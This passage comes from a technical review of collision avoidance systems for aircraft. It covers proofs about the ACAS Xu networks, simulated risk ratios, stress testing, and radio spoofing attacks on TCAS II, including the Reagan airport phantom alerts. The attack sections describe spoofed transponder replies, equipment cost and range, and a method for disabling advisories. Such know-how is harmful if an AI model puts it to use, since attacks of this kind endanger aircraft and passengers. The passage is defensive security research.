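Each of the ten properties fixes the speeds and headings and varies only the ownship's starting position, by up to 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forwards or backwards. Only one covers a head-on encounter, because air traffic rules normally keep aircraft flying in opposite directions at least 1,000 ft apart in altitude. Two forward-analysis tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten properties.

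Both tools had to limit the number of sets they followed. When a set of positions could lead to two different advisories, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues kept each part of the set paired with its own advisory. Combining every advisory with every position would have included pairs that never occur together. In their worked example, the pairing reduces the number of sets after ten decisions from 781,250 to 512. An earlier method based on interval bounds had verified only 75 per cent of the starting area in the seven cases where the intruder approaches from one side.

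The ten proofs do not conflict with Bak and Tran's collisions, because they cover different encounters. The intruder is at most three times as fast as the ownship in the proofs, but it was eight to ten times as fast in the crossing and overtaking collisions. The proofs also involve only the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, and they assume the controller acts every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say they chose the ten cases to test the tools, not to cover every encounter.

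In two of the ten cases, the tail chase and the head-on approach, the two tools computed different advisories at one step and different paths from then on. Across 1,000 simulated flights of the tail chase, the ownship's sideways position differed between the tools by an average of 243 ft. The likely cause is a small numerical difference near a boundary between advisories, where it can change the advised turn. Both sets of paths were safe despite the different advisories.

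Nnenum took an average of 172 seconds per property, while NNV took 39 hours. Nnenum was faster mainly because it splits a set only when necessary and uses a simpler calculation for the aircraft's motion.

### Proofs with no time limit

A forward analysis covers a fixed number of seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer removed this limit for vertical collision avoidance by starting from a proof about the aircraft's motion (*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, 2024).

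Let *I* be a set of situations in which a collision is still avoidable, and let *A*(*s*) be the advisories that are safe in situation *s*. Suppose that someone has proved that flying any advisory in *A*(*s*) avoids a collision and leaves the aircraft in another situation in *I*. To prove the network safe, it is then enough to check one decision:

$$\text{for every } s \in I:\quad N(s) \in A(s)$$

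If the network always chooses a safe advisory, the aircraft are still in *I* when it makes its next decision, so the same argument applies to every later decision. The solver can therefore prove that the whole encounter is safe by checking a property of single decisions. It does not have to simulate any flight, because the definitions of *I* and *A* already include the physics. Jeannin and colleagues had worked out and proved these definitions for ACAS X using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

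Ordinary solvers accept only linear inequalities, but the conditions for a safe advisory are nonlinear because an aircraft accelerating at a constant rate covers a distance proportional to the square of the time. Teuber and colleagues enclosed the resulting curves between straight lines, used nnenum to find regions that might contain a violation, and then checked each region exactly. The exact check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within each region, which leaves only the few inputs as unknowns.

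They applied this to vertical networks with 270 hidden units, one network for each previous advisory, and an intruder in level flight. The analysis covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 ft, ownship climb and descent rates of up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. It left out the clear-of-conflict advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
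| Do not climb | Proved | 0 |
| Do not descend | Proved | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 7,846 |

Each proof took about 20 minutes. Each refuted network took longer, between 3.7 and 5.5 hours, because the tool kept running until it had found every unsafe region. In one counterexample, the ownship is under a command to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more when the network switches the command to a descent. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the straight-line approximation alone had produced false alarms.

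These counterexamples differ from Bak and Tran's in where they start. Bak and Tran traced each collision back to an intruder beyond the system's range, so the networks themselves flew the aircraft into the collision. Teuber and colleagues start from any situation in which a collision is still avoidable, and some of those situations may never arise if the same controller has been flying from the beginning. Their refutations show that the networks make fatal mistakes in certain situations, but not how often encounters lead to those situations. The number of regions does not measure this either, because regions can be of any size.

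The results also do not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VCAS, which covers a smaller set of networks with 125 hidden units each. Several sets of vertical networks are called VCAS, and a proof for one set does not transfer to another.

Teuber and colleagues object that quantisation analyses only a substitute for the real controller. This is a fair criticism of Bak and Tran's proofs, but not of their counterexamples, which they confirmed in the original networks. However, the dynamic-logic method needs a safe set worked out in advance, as Jeannin and colleagues had done for climbs and descents. Bak and Tran's method needs no such set, and it handled turns at a wide range of speeds.

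### The vertical benchmark in competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse whole control systems. It includes a small vertical benchmark based on VCAS, with nine networks of 100 hidden units each. The ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above a level intruder, descending towards it at one of four rates, with 25 seconds until the aircraft meet. Over the next ten seconds, the altitude difference must stay above 100 ft. Each advisory allows the pilot several accelerations, so the tools assume either the middle one every time or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The four descent rates and two pilot assumptions give eight cases.

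| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists these same eight answers for CORA, NNV and CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to whole control systems. JuliaReach ran only the four middle-acceleration cases and gave the same answers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists the same answers for CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach; NNV did not take part that year. CORA and CROWN-Reach took less than half a second per case.

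The refutations are weaker evidence against the networks than they look. During the ten seconds that the benchmark checks, the intruder is still 15 to 24 seconds away horizontally, so flying within 100 ft of its altitude is not yet a near mid-air collision. In four of the five refuted cases, no controller could have met the requirement. For example, if the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder and is descending at 25.5 ft/s, it can't stay 100 ft above even if it immediately applies the model's strongest upward acceleration, a third of gravity (10.7 ft/s²). It is 108.9 ft above the intruder after one second and 99.5 ft after two. If it starts out descending at 28.5 ft/s, it falls further below the 100 ft limit.

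The exception is the case at 22.5 ft/s with the worst acceleration. A controller could have passed it by ordering the strongest climb immediately, so that refutation reflects the network's output. The competition is still a useful check that independent tools agree, but each case covers only four feet of altitude and a single descent rate. CORA and JuliaReach also needed custom programs for this benchmark because neither supports switching between several networks.

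The full problem for the ACAS Xu networks is much larger. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed a series of benchmarks that builds up to it by letting more and more of the starting conditions vary. Sheikhi and Bak judged the last benchmark, in which the intruder's position and heading and both aircraft's speeds vary, to be too hard for the tools available at the time. Bak and Tran could search that whole range only because they had rounded the inputs.

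### An intruder that manoeuvres

Most of these results assume an intruder that flies straight or stays level. If it can manoeuvre, a proof has to cover every sequence of moves it might make as well as every starting position. Sheikhi and Bak simulated encounters in which the intruder held a constant turn but did not aim for the ownship. In their most varied set, with the aircraft at the same altitude, the collision rate was 0.0008 per cent when the intruder flew straight and between 0.04 and 0.06 per cent when it turned, at least fifty times higher.

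Against an intruder that does aim for it, the answer depends on which aircraft can manoeuvre harder. Suppose that both start level at the same altitude, and ignore any limits on their climb rates. In VCAS, a strengthened climb accelerates the ownship at 10.7 ft/s² or more, and the model lets the intruder accelerate at up to 4.0 ft/s². If the intruder stays level, the ownship needs about 4.3 seconds to gain 100 ft of separation:

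$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100}{10.7}} \approx 4.3\ \text{s}$$

If the intruder follows the ownship upwards as hard as it can, the ownship accelerates away from it at only 6.7 ft/s² and needs 5.5 seconds. If the intruder can accelerate as hard as the ownship, the separation never grows. Julian and Kochenderfer's method likewise gives no guarantee when the intruder has as much control as the ownship. Sheikhi and Bak consider the horizontal case clearly unsafe if the intruder is faster and keeps turning towards the ownship, but less clear if the intruder is slower.

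Mathematicians describe such a contest as a game. The ownship can win from situation *s* if *s* belongs to a set *W* that contains no near mid-air collisions and has this property:

$$\text{for every } s \in W \text{ there is an } a \text{ such that, for every } u:\quad F(s,a,u) \in W$$

Here *a* is the ownship's advisory, *u* is the intruder's move, and *F* gives the resulting situation. The order matters because the ownship has to choose an advisory that works against every move the intruder could make. The set *W* resembles Teuber and colleagues' set *I*, but it is usually smaller because the intruder now has choices too.

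Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer modelled ACAS X as a game between two players, the ownship and the intruder, who decide independently. They derived conditions on the aircraft's positions and speeds and proved that, under these conditions, the ownship always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. The proof does not guarantee that a network will choose such a manoeuvre.

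Proving a network safe against a hostile intruder would require checking its decisions against conditions of this kind. Teuber and colleagues did so for an airship steered by a neural network, with the wind as the opponent. The network performed very well on average, but it was provably unsafe over large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts. For aircraft, they searched non-exhaustively for counterexamples with a climbing or descending intruder. They found some even for the two previous advisories for which they had proved the network safe against a level intruder.

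### Why good single decisions can still end in a collision

The ACAS Xu networks satisfy 139 of the 186 standard queries, but none of the ten properties they test applies to any decision in Bak and Tran's overtaking collision. The property for distant traffic, for example, covers only an intruder whose heading is almost exactly opposite to the ownship's, and the intruder in this collision was flying in nearly the same direction. A set of networks could therefore satisfy every query and still produce the same collision.

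Adding more properties of the same type might not help. At any one second of the encounter, an engineer would see a fast aircraft approaching from behind and a gentle turn in response, which seems reasonable. The turn is wrong only because of where it leads almost a minute later. All of these decisions would satisfy a property such as "turn if an intruder is approaching". The networks also tend to repeat the previous advisory, so the first right turn made the next 46 more likely.

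The property that Teuber and colleagues checked rules out such chains because it defines a safe advisory partly by what can happen afterwards. The ten standard properties are not derived from a set of situations that the aircraft can never leave, so satisfying them at one moment does not guarantee anything about the next.

Better compression might not remove the collisions either. Jeannin and colleagues found unsafe advisories in the original proposal for ACAS X, which used tables rather than neural networks. The unpublished prototype table behind the ACAS Xu networks may contain the same right-turn advisory.

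## Simulated encounters, random and hostile

A proof over a whole encounter gives unlikely cases the same weight as common ones. Designers and regulators usually want to know how much safer a system makes ordinary traffic, so they simulate large numbers of encounters and count the near mid-air collisions with and without the system.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are near each other. Katz and colleagues explain that engineers built the models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. The engineers fitted two Bayesian networks to the tracks, using tables of how the probability of one variable depends on others. The first network gives starting situations, and the second gives how speeds, turns and climbs change from one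 moment to the next. Together they generate new encounters that keep the patterns of real traffic, such as aircraft tending to fly faster at high altitudes.

If air traffic control is directing both aircraft, the model samples their paths jointly, because one controller's instructions affect both. For aircraft flying by sight, it samples each path separately. According to *em overview*, a guide to the public models, these models represent situations in which a collision avoidance system would probably issue an alert. The collision rate per simulated encounter is therefore far higher than the rate per flight.

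The usual summary is the risk ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{near mid-air collisions with the system}}{\text{near mid-air collisions without it}}$$

The eightfold reduction in risk cited earlier for TCAS II is a risk ratio of about 12 per cent.

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon et al., 2026) compared two rules for choosing which way an Amazon delivery drone should dodge a crewed aircraft. The study simulated 10,000 encounters with each rule and again with no avoidance. It counted a collision when the other aircraft entered a cylinder around the drone 7 m in radius and 7 m high, or a somewhat larger sphere for balloons. Without avoidance there were 980 collisions.

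| | Rule 1: steer away from the intruder's predicted position | Rule 2: steer away from the "plane of danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 947 | 955 |
| Collisions not prevented | 33 | 25 |
| Collisions caused | 48 | 9 |
| Total with the rule | 81 | 34 |
| Risk ratio | 8.3% | 3.5% |

Both rules are short geometric formulas, not learned ones. The second works better because the drone can measure the intruder's direction much more accurately than its distance. The intruder may therefore pass almost anywhere near the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight, so the safest move is to leave that plane.

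The risk ratio also depends on the traffic. Hot-air balloons account for 566 of the 980 collisions, and both rules avoided all but one of those. Without the balloons, the risk ratios rise to 19 and 8 per cent. The ranking of the rules also changed when Callari and colleagues reduced the vertical room for manoeuvre from 30 m to 15 m, with the first rule at 8.8 per cent and the second at 12.7 per cent.

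### What random sampling found, and what it missed

Julian and colleagues tested the single large network in 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise before they split the controller into 45 networks. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.272 per 10,000 encounters with the network and 1.546 with the table. If every encounter counts equally, that is about 191 events with the network and 232 with the table. Bak and Tran cite this test for the average risk of the compressed logic, about one in ten thousand, but the test did not involve the 45 networks in which Bak and Tran found collisions. Those 45 networks are closer to the arrays that Julian and colleagues later tested on 10 million encounters. Neither test gives a risk ratio, because neither includes a collision rate for aircraft with no system.

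Bak and Tran also note that such a total does not separate the causes of the collisions. A near mid-air collision in a noisy simulation could come from a bad sensor reading, an intruder that turned at the wrong moment or a mistake by the controller. They therefore ran random simulations under the ideal conditions of their backward search. Each run started with the aircraft just beyond the networks' range, and the simulator drew directions, headings and speeds uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 batches for aircraft with converging altitudes.

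| | Same altitude | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe encounters per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate frequency | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe random encounter | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a reported collision from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A single batch would have been enough to show that the networks are unsafe when the aircraft are at the same altitude. When altitude changes, a batch has about a 93 per cent chance of containing no failures. A failure then also requires a starting time to loss of vertical separation that brings the aircraft to the same altitude just as they meet horizontally.

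Even 150 million runs of each kind produced no failures at the extreme speeds where the backward search found them. Bak and Tran describe the typical unsafe case as a fast ownship and a slow intruder, but in their data the intruder was faster, averaging 998 ft/s to the ownship's 133 ft/s at the same altitude. The slowest intruder they report in these cases flew at 928 ft/s, compared with 390 ft/s in one collision from the backward search. One of the published figures is probably a misprint, because they give the intruder's speed a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s, and speeds between 928 and 1,200 ft/s that average 998 ft/s cannot have a standard deviation above about 119 ft/s.

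These frequencies measure how easily random sampling can miss an existing failure. They do not estimate risk in service, because real traffic is not evenly distributed over every speed and direction.

Rare failure rates are hard to estimate with encounter models too. If each encounter has a probability *p* of failure, *N* runs produce about *pN* failures, and the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(*pN*). Reducing that error to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, which requires about 100 billion runs if *p* is one in a billion.

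Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The simulator draws encounters from an altered distribution *q*, in which dangerous ones are more common than in the traffic distribution *p*, and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures } x_i} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

If the simulator draws a certain kind of encounter 100 times as often as it occurs in traffic, each failure of that kind counts as one hundredth of a failure. Katz and colleagues note that choosing the sampling distribution *q* is difficult. If some type of failure is still rare under *q*, the estimate can miss it.

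### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing deliberately searches for failures, favouring the most likely ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS Xa in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. ACAS Xa, the system for airliners, uses a lookup table rather than a neural network.

The search controls the random events in a simulation and learns which ones lead to a near mid-air collision. At each step it receives a reward:

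$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

*R*ᴇ is a fixed, non-negative bonus, and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft, so a near miss scores higher than a wide one. The last line is the logarithm of the probability of the random event *x* in situation *s*. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among encounters that end in failure, the most probable has the highest total. One manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the total about as much as ten in a row with even chances.

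Lee and colleagues had only a compiled version of the collision avoidance software and could not see its internal state. They therefore searched over the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising point and try a different continuation. The method works for any controller that runs in a simulator, including a neural network.

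Both aircraft carried ACAS Xa and had perfect sensors, and both pilots obeyed every advisory, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random sampling found none in the same computing time. The starting situations were already likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and the search steered them towards one, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate.

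In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others involved tight turns, pilots who flew against the advisory before obeying it, or an aircraft that suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Most of the failures had more than one cause.

The most useful discovery was a failure in encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates manoeuvres through messages between pairs of aircraft, and in some encounters all three received conflicting messages. The system then instructed all three to hold the same vertical rate, so they kept converging without gaining any vertical separation. Under the model, one such encounter was billions of times more likely than another three-aircraft failure, in which the middle aircraft was trapped between the other two. The ACAS X developers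 already knew of the problem and were working on it, as were those responsible for TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search when one failed and the other did not. For each of 2,700 starting situations, they kept the ten highest-scoring flight paths. These included 28 near mid-air collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from 10 starting situations, and, in a second search, 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 starting situations. Comparing the number of starting situations is probably fairer than comparing the number of collisions, since paths from the same start are likely to resemble each other.

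In one of the 28, both aircraft were flying towards each other's altitude at over 70 ft/s. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could respond. It then strengthened the advisories in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS issued no advisory in its version of the encounter, and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues connect this failure with ACAS X deliberately alerting later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary advisories.

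### Intruders trained to collide

Adaptive stress testing tests for accidents, because its reward penalises unlikely behaviour. Lee and colleagues reasonably treat sudden, aggressive manoeuvres as extremely rare, since pilots do not normally fly that way, but a hostile pilot might. To model a hostile pilot, a researcher can remove the probability term from the reward and reward the intruder only for getting close and colliding.

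Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with cars in a racing simulator. At each step, the hostile car received:

$$R_t = 200\,\eta - d$$

Here η is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the distance to the target. One hostile car trained against a driver that had learned by reinforcement learning, and another trained against a conventional driver that used a model of the car to plan ahead. The results are averages over 100 runs.

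| | Learned driver | Conventional driver |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes the hostile car needed | 890 | 470 |
| Time to collision | 51.3 s | 22.4 s |
| Hostile car's total reward | 15,400 | 13,900 |

The learned driver avoided a collision for more than twice as long. Behzadan and Munir still consider it less robust in one respect, because the hostile car received a higher total reward against it. Total reward seems a poor measure of avoidance. The reward at any step is at most 200, so if the totals cover a single run, each includes at least 70 steps in contact with the target and mostly reflects what happened after the first collision.

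The experiment also did not include a random or indifferent car for comparison, so it does not measure how much the hostile training shortened the time to collision. It tested only one learned driver and one conventional driver, which is too few to establish which type is safer in general.

Behzadan and Munir propose two further goals for a hostile vehicle but did not test them. It could force the target into a third vehicle, or use the target's avoidance manoeuvres to push it off its route. An aircraft that always turns away from traffic might be vulnerable to both, even if the intruder never hits it.

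Researchers have also trained drones to chase other drones. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) describes a simulated interceptor for targets that fly at up to 10 m/s. Training the interceptor with realistic flight dynamics, instead of modelling it as a moving point, raised interception rates by at least 30 per cent on average. But the target flew at constant speed, stayed in the interceptor's view and did not try to escape, so the experiment did not test collision avoidance.

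Neither study tested the ACAS Xu networks against a trained intruder. The closest evidence is Sheikhi and Bak's finding that intruders in a constant turn raised the collision rate at least fiftyfold, although they were not aiming for the ownship. A trained intruder's failure to cause a collision would not prove the networks safe, because a better one might succeed, and only a game-based proof could rule that out.

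### Average risk and worst cases

A good risk ratio can hide collisions that the system itself causes, as Bak and Tran note of their overtaking case. In the delivery drone results, the first rule reduced collisions by more than 90 per cent but caused 48 of the 81 that remained. Conventional systems such as TCAS can also induce collisions, and Tang, Piera and Guasch built a model to identify those that its advisories can cause in congested airspace.

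A few such collisions do not make a system bad. Every controller with imperfect information will sometimes turn the wrong way, and the drone's second rule prevented 955 collisions and caused nine. Removing a particular failure can also worsen another part of a system's performance. Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by alerting earlier, but would then issue more unnecessary advisories.

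A search for worst cases can't settle that trade-off, because it doesn't measure how often those cases occur. In Bak and Tran's overtaking collision, the ownship flies at about 68 knots and the intruder at about 650. Whether such aircraft ever meet at the required angle depends on traffic. If a designer changed the logic to prevent this collision, only a simulation of ordinary encounters could show whether the change had made more common encounters more dangerous.

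The average is itself uncertain because it depends on which encounters the simulation includes. Lee and colleagues cite tests in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 17 per cent lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS on one set of encounters and 54 per cent lower on another. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, used a figure of about 20 per cent when it proposed international rules for ACAS X.

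Researchers would resolve part of the dispute by counting the collisions a system causes separately from those it fails to prevent. To tell them apart, they only need to replay each failed encounter with the system switched off. Julian and colleagues published only totals, so the number of near mid-air collisions their networks caused is unknown.

Separate counts would not measure the danger from a hostile intruder, because encounter models are built from the flights of ordinary pilots, who were not trying to cause a collision. An attacker could deliberately create a situation that almost never arises by chance. For that threat, a single confirmed counterexample is more informative than the average over millions of encounters. The attacker would still need an aircraft capable of flying that encounter, which in the overtaking case means a fast jet.

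## False radio signals: simulation, laboratory and service

The experiments on altered inputs assumed that an attacker had access to the data inside the aircraft's computer. An attacker with a radio transmitter doesn't need that access, because a collision avoidance system detects most other traffic from radio signals it cannot authenticate.

### What the signals carry

Aircraft use two generations of transponder. The older type, Mode A/C, answers any interrogation with an identity code or an altitude. The newer type, Mode S, gives each aircraft a unique address, so another aircraft can interrogate it individually. Many Mode S transponders also send ADS-B broadcasts, which include position, altitude and velocity.

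TCAS and ACAS X listen to these transmissions and begin interrogating an aircraft directly as it comes close. They time its replies to find its distance and measure the direction the replies come from. They take its altitude from the replies rather than measuring it.

None of these messages carries authentication, meaning cryptographic proof of who sent it. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* that authentication is difficult to add because it would require new standards, equipment and certification, and because two aircraft that could not verify each other's identity might then fail to avoid each other.

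The distance measurement has given TCAS some protection. A phantom aircraft normally appears at least as far away as the transmitter that creates it, and each microsecond of extra delay in the reply adds 150 m. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier attempt whose replies were so slow that the phantom would have appeared about 908 km away.

An ADS-B broadcast has no such protection, because the position is whatever the sender puts in the message. That position normally comes from satellite navigation, so it can also be wrong when nobody is targeting collision avoidance. GPS interference affects about 900 flights a day, according to a researcher quoted in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), and it sets off false terrain warnings on some of them. The required check by transponder interrogation does not depend on GPS,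 so it can expose a false position.

### Phantom aircraft in simulation

Smith and colleagues tested the published code for ACAS Xa, the table-based system for airliners, on 6,000 flight paths recorded around six airports in Europe and the United States. Their attacker stays at a fixed point on the ground near the airport and needs specialist equipment, including a transmitter far stronger than the law allows. The attacker answers the aircraft's interrogations, and so can choose the phantom aircraft's altitude but not its distance or direction.

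For each flight, a search tried different versions of the attack and kept the one with the most severe effect. The table gives the share of flights in which that version produced at least one advisory.

| Flights | Number | With an advisory |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,000 | 44.0% |
| Descending | 2,763 | 67.8% |
| Climbing | 1,134 | 30.4% |
| Level | 2,103 | 20.1% |
| Started and ended between 2,350 and 13,306 ft | 2,456 | 78.9% |
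| Neither started nor ended in that range | 2,779 | 6.4% |

Altitude matters because a high aircraft is never close enough to a transmitter on the ground. Altitude also seems to explain much of the difference between airports, from 63 per cent of flights at Heathrow to 19 per cent at Washington Dulles, where the fewest flights passed through the vulnerable altitudes.

Smith and colleagues at one point describe the 44 per cent as the success rate of random attacks, which understates the simulated attacker's advantage. The search could replay the same flight path until it found an attack that worked, whereas a real attacker gets one attempt at each aircraft. But the search tried only two transmitter positions per flight, so it may have missed better attacks. The success rate in practice could therefore be higher or lower than 44 per cent.

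The successful attacks moved the aircraft an average of 590 ft from its original altitude, assuming the crew obeyed at once. Aircraft waiting to land often circle in stacks with 1,000 ft between them, so a deviation of that size could set off real advisories in the aircraft above or below. Smith and colleagues still consider a mid-air collision unlikely, because the attacker cannot steer the aircraft precisely and the aircraft's collision avoidance system continues to respond to genuine traffic.

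Repeated false alarms may do more harm than any one manoeuvre they trigger. In an earlier simulator study with 30 pilots, those who thought the system was malfunctioning tended to reduce its sensitivity or switch it to standby, which would have left them with less protection, or none, against a real intruder.

### A working attack on certified equipment

Longo and colleagues carried out the first working radio attacks on a certified TCAS II unit, in a laboratory set up so that no signals escaped. They made phantom aircraft appear on the cockpit display and approach until the unit ordered a manoeuvre. In 25 runs with a moving phantom, the displayed distance was typically within about 125 m of what they intended.

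The attack used purpose-built software and roughly $10,000 of commercial equipment. It could make a phantom appear right on top of an aircraft up to 4.2 km from the attacker. Faster computers could extend this range to a theoretical limit of about 19 km.

Longo and colleagues estimate an 80 per cent chance of triggering an advisory in the 16 seconds that an airliner at cruising speed takes to cover 4.2 km. The example is odd because an airliner at that speed is usually about 10 km up, out of reach from the ground. Near an airport it flies lower and more slowly, which would give the attacker more time. But the laboratory had no other traffic on the radio channel, and an attacker outside the laboratory would need a powerful transmitter and would have to know precisely where the target was.

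A second attack stopped the unit from issuing advisories. It worked immediately every time, and Longo and colleagues warn that it takes little expertise. ACAS X is not vulnerable to it, because its logic does not use the setting the attack changes.

The manufacturers that replied accepted the findings but planned no changes, because the flaws lie in the standard rather than in any one product. Longo and colleagues kept the attack software private.

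The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on both flaws, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, in January 2025. The advisory uses a standard severity scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Severity (CVSS version 4) | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom aircraft | 6.0 | None available |
| Advisories switched off | 7.1 | Upgrade to ACAS X or to a newer transponder |

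The advisory's headline score of 7.1 is therefore for the flaw that operators can fix. CISA knew of no real attacks and judged both flaws "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting". It also described both as highly complex to exploit, but it scored the second flaw's complexity as low, which agrees with the laboratory result.

Some defences do not require every aircraft to change at once. An aircraft could compare the altitude in a reply with the vertical angle at which the signal arrives. A transmitter on the ground could then no longer imitate an aircraft overhead, which it must do to make the system order a descent. An aircraft could also measure the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion, to check whether the sender is approaching. Longo and colleagues consider these two checks the most practical. Cryptography would be stronger, but an attacker can pretend to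 have older equipment as long as the system accepts it.

Smith and colleagues suggest monitoring from the ground, because an attacker's transmitter has to be powerful, which makes it easy to detect. Covering the whole area around an airport would be very expensive, so they propose using simulations to choose where to put the sensors. They also suggest that aircraft flag suspicious traffic to the crew rather than ignore it, because it might be real.

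### The false alerts at Reagan airport

For more than three hours on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Washington's Reagan airport received collision warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. Longo, Ratto and colleagues reconstructed the events in *Unknown Target* (2026) from recorded radio calls and the messages that aircraft broadcast when they receive an advisory. Eight airliners received advisories to descend, although two of the crews reported being only about 1,200 ft up. Two more airliners received only traffic alerts, which warn of another aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre. Three of the aircraft broke off their approaches.

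Senator Ted Cruz blamed the alerts on Secret Service and Navy tests of counter-drone technology, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. FlightGlobal reports that the acting head of the FAA, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account at the hearing. The Secret Service denied it, according to Flying's *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*.

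In April 2025, Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two U.S. House committees, gave more detail in a letter (2025). They wrote that the FAA had analyzed radio signals and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system within certain frequency limits, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside the agreed requirements and without notice. Larsen and Thompson also reported ten advisories, including some to Coast Guard aircraft, and mentioned an internal investigation by the Department of Homeland Security.

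*Unknown Target* calls the event a cyberattack, but its evidence shows only what kind of signal was sent, not who sent it or why. The supposed aircraft reported almost exactly the same altitude throughout and appeared, on average, less than 400 m away. Circles drawn around each airliner at the reported distances did not meet at one point, as they would have if the aircraft had been stationary and the distances correct. Either something flew alongside one airliner after another without any crew or radar seeing it, or the distances were false. Longo and colleagues conclude that a transmitter on the ground was imitating an aircraft with an older transponder. In the laboratory, they reproduced an attack of this kind, which made a phantom aircraft appear about 1.9 km closer than the transmitter.

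This is compatible with the FAA's explanation. Longo and colleagues themselves suggest that a counter-drone system could deliberately create phantom traffic to keep drones out of a protected area. They estimate that the transmitter was close to a restricted zone near the approach path. The zone's score of 94.1 per cent measures how well it fits the data relative to the best-fitting location, not the probability that there was an attack or that the transmitter was in the zone. They also warn that "detection alone does not constitute attribution", since a hostile state could place a transmitter near a government site to throw suspicion on it.

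There is no public evidence of a hostile sender. It is unclear whether the equipment generated a phantom aircraft by design or stray transmissions happened to resemble one, though stray transmissions seem hard to reconcile with such a steady altitude over three hours. Either way, the events weaken CISA's assessment, because false signals triggered advisories on ordinary airliners outside a laboratory.

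Shepardson repeated the attribution in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, published in February 2026 after safety concerns about another counter-drone test briefly closed El Paso airport. In July 2026 the FAA's researchers took part in trials of counter-drone systems in Florida and analysed the radio effects for airports, according to the FAA's *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (2026). Two months later the US Government Accountability Office reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that the FAA had identified jamming and false signals as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and could not detect all such threats in real time.

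Longo and colleagues propose a way to locate a transmitter from the alert messages that aircraft already broadcast. In simulations of the kind of attack they think most likely, the method's estimate was typically within 855 m of the true position. Applied to the Reagan data, it narrowed the source to an area of 4.3 km² after the first two aircraft, within 40 minutes of the first alert. That area is only a 33 per cent confidence region, so by the method's estimate the transmitter was more likely to be outside it than inside.

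### Why the type of logic makes little difference

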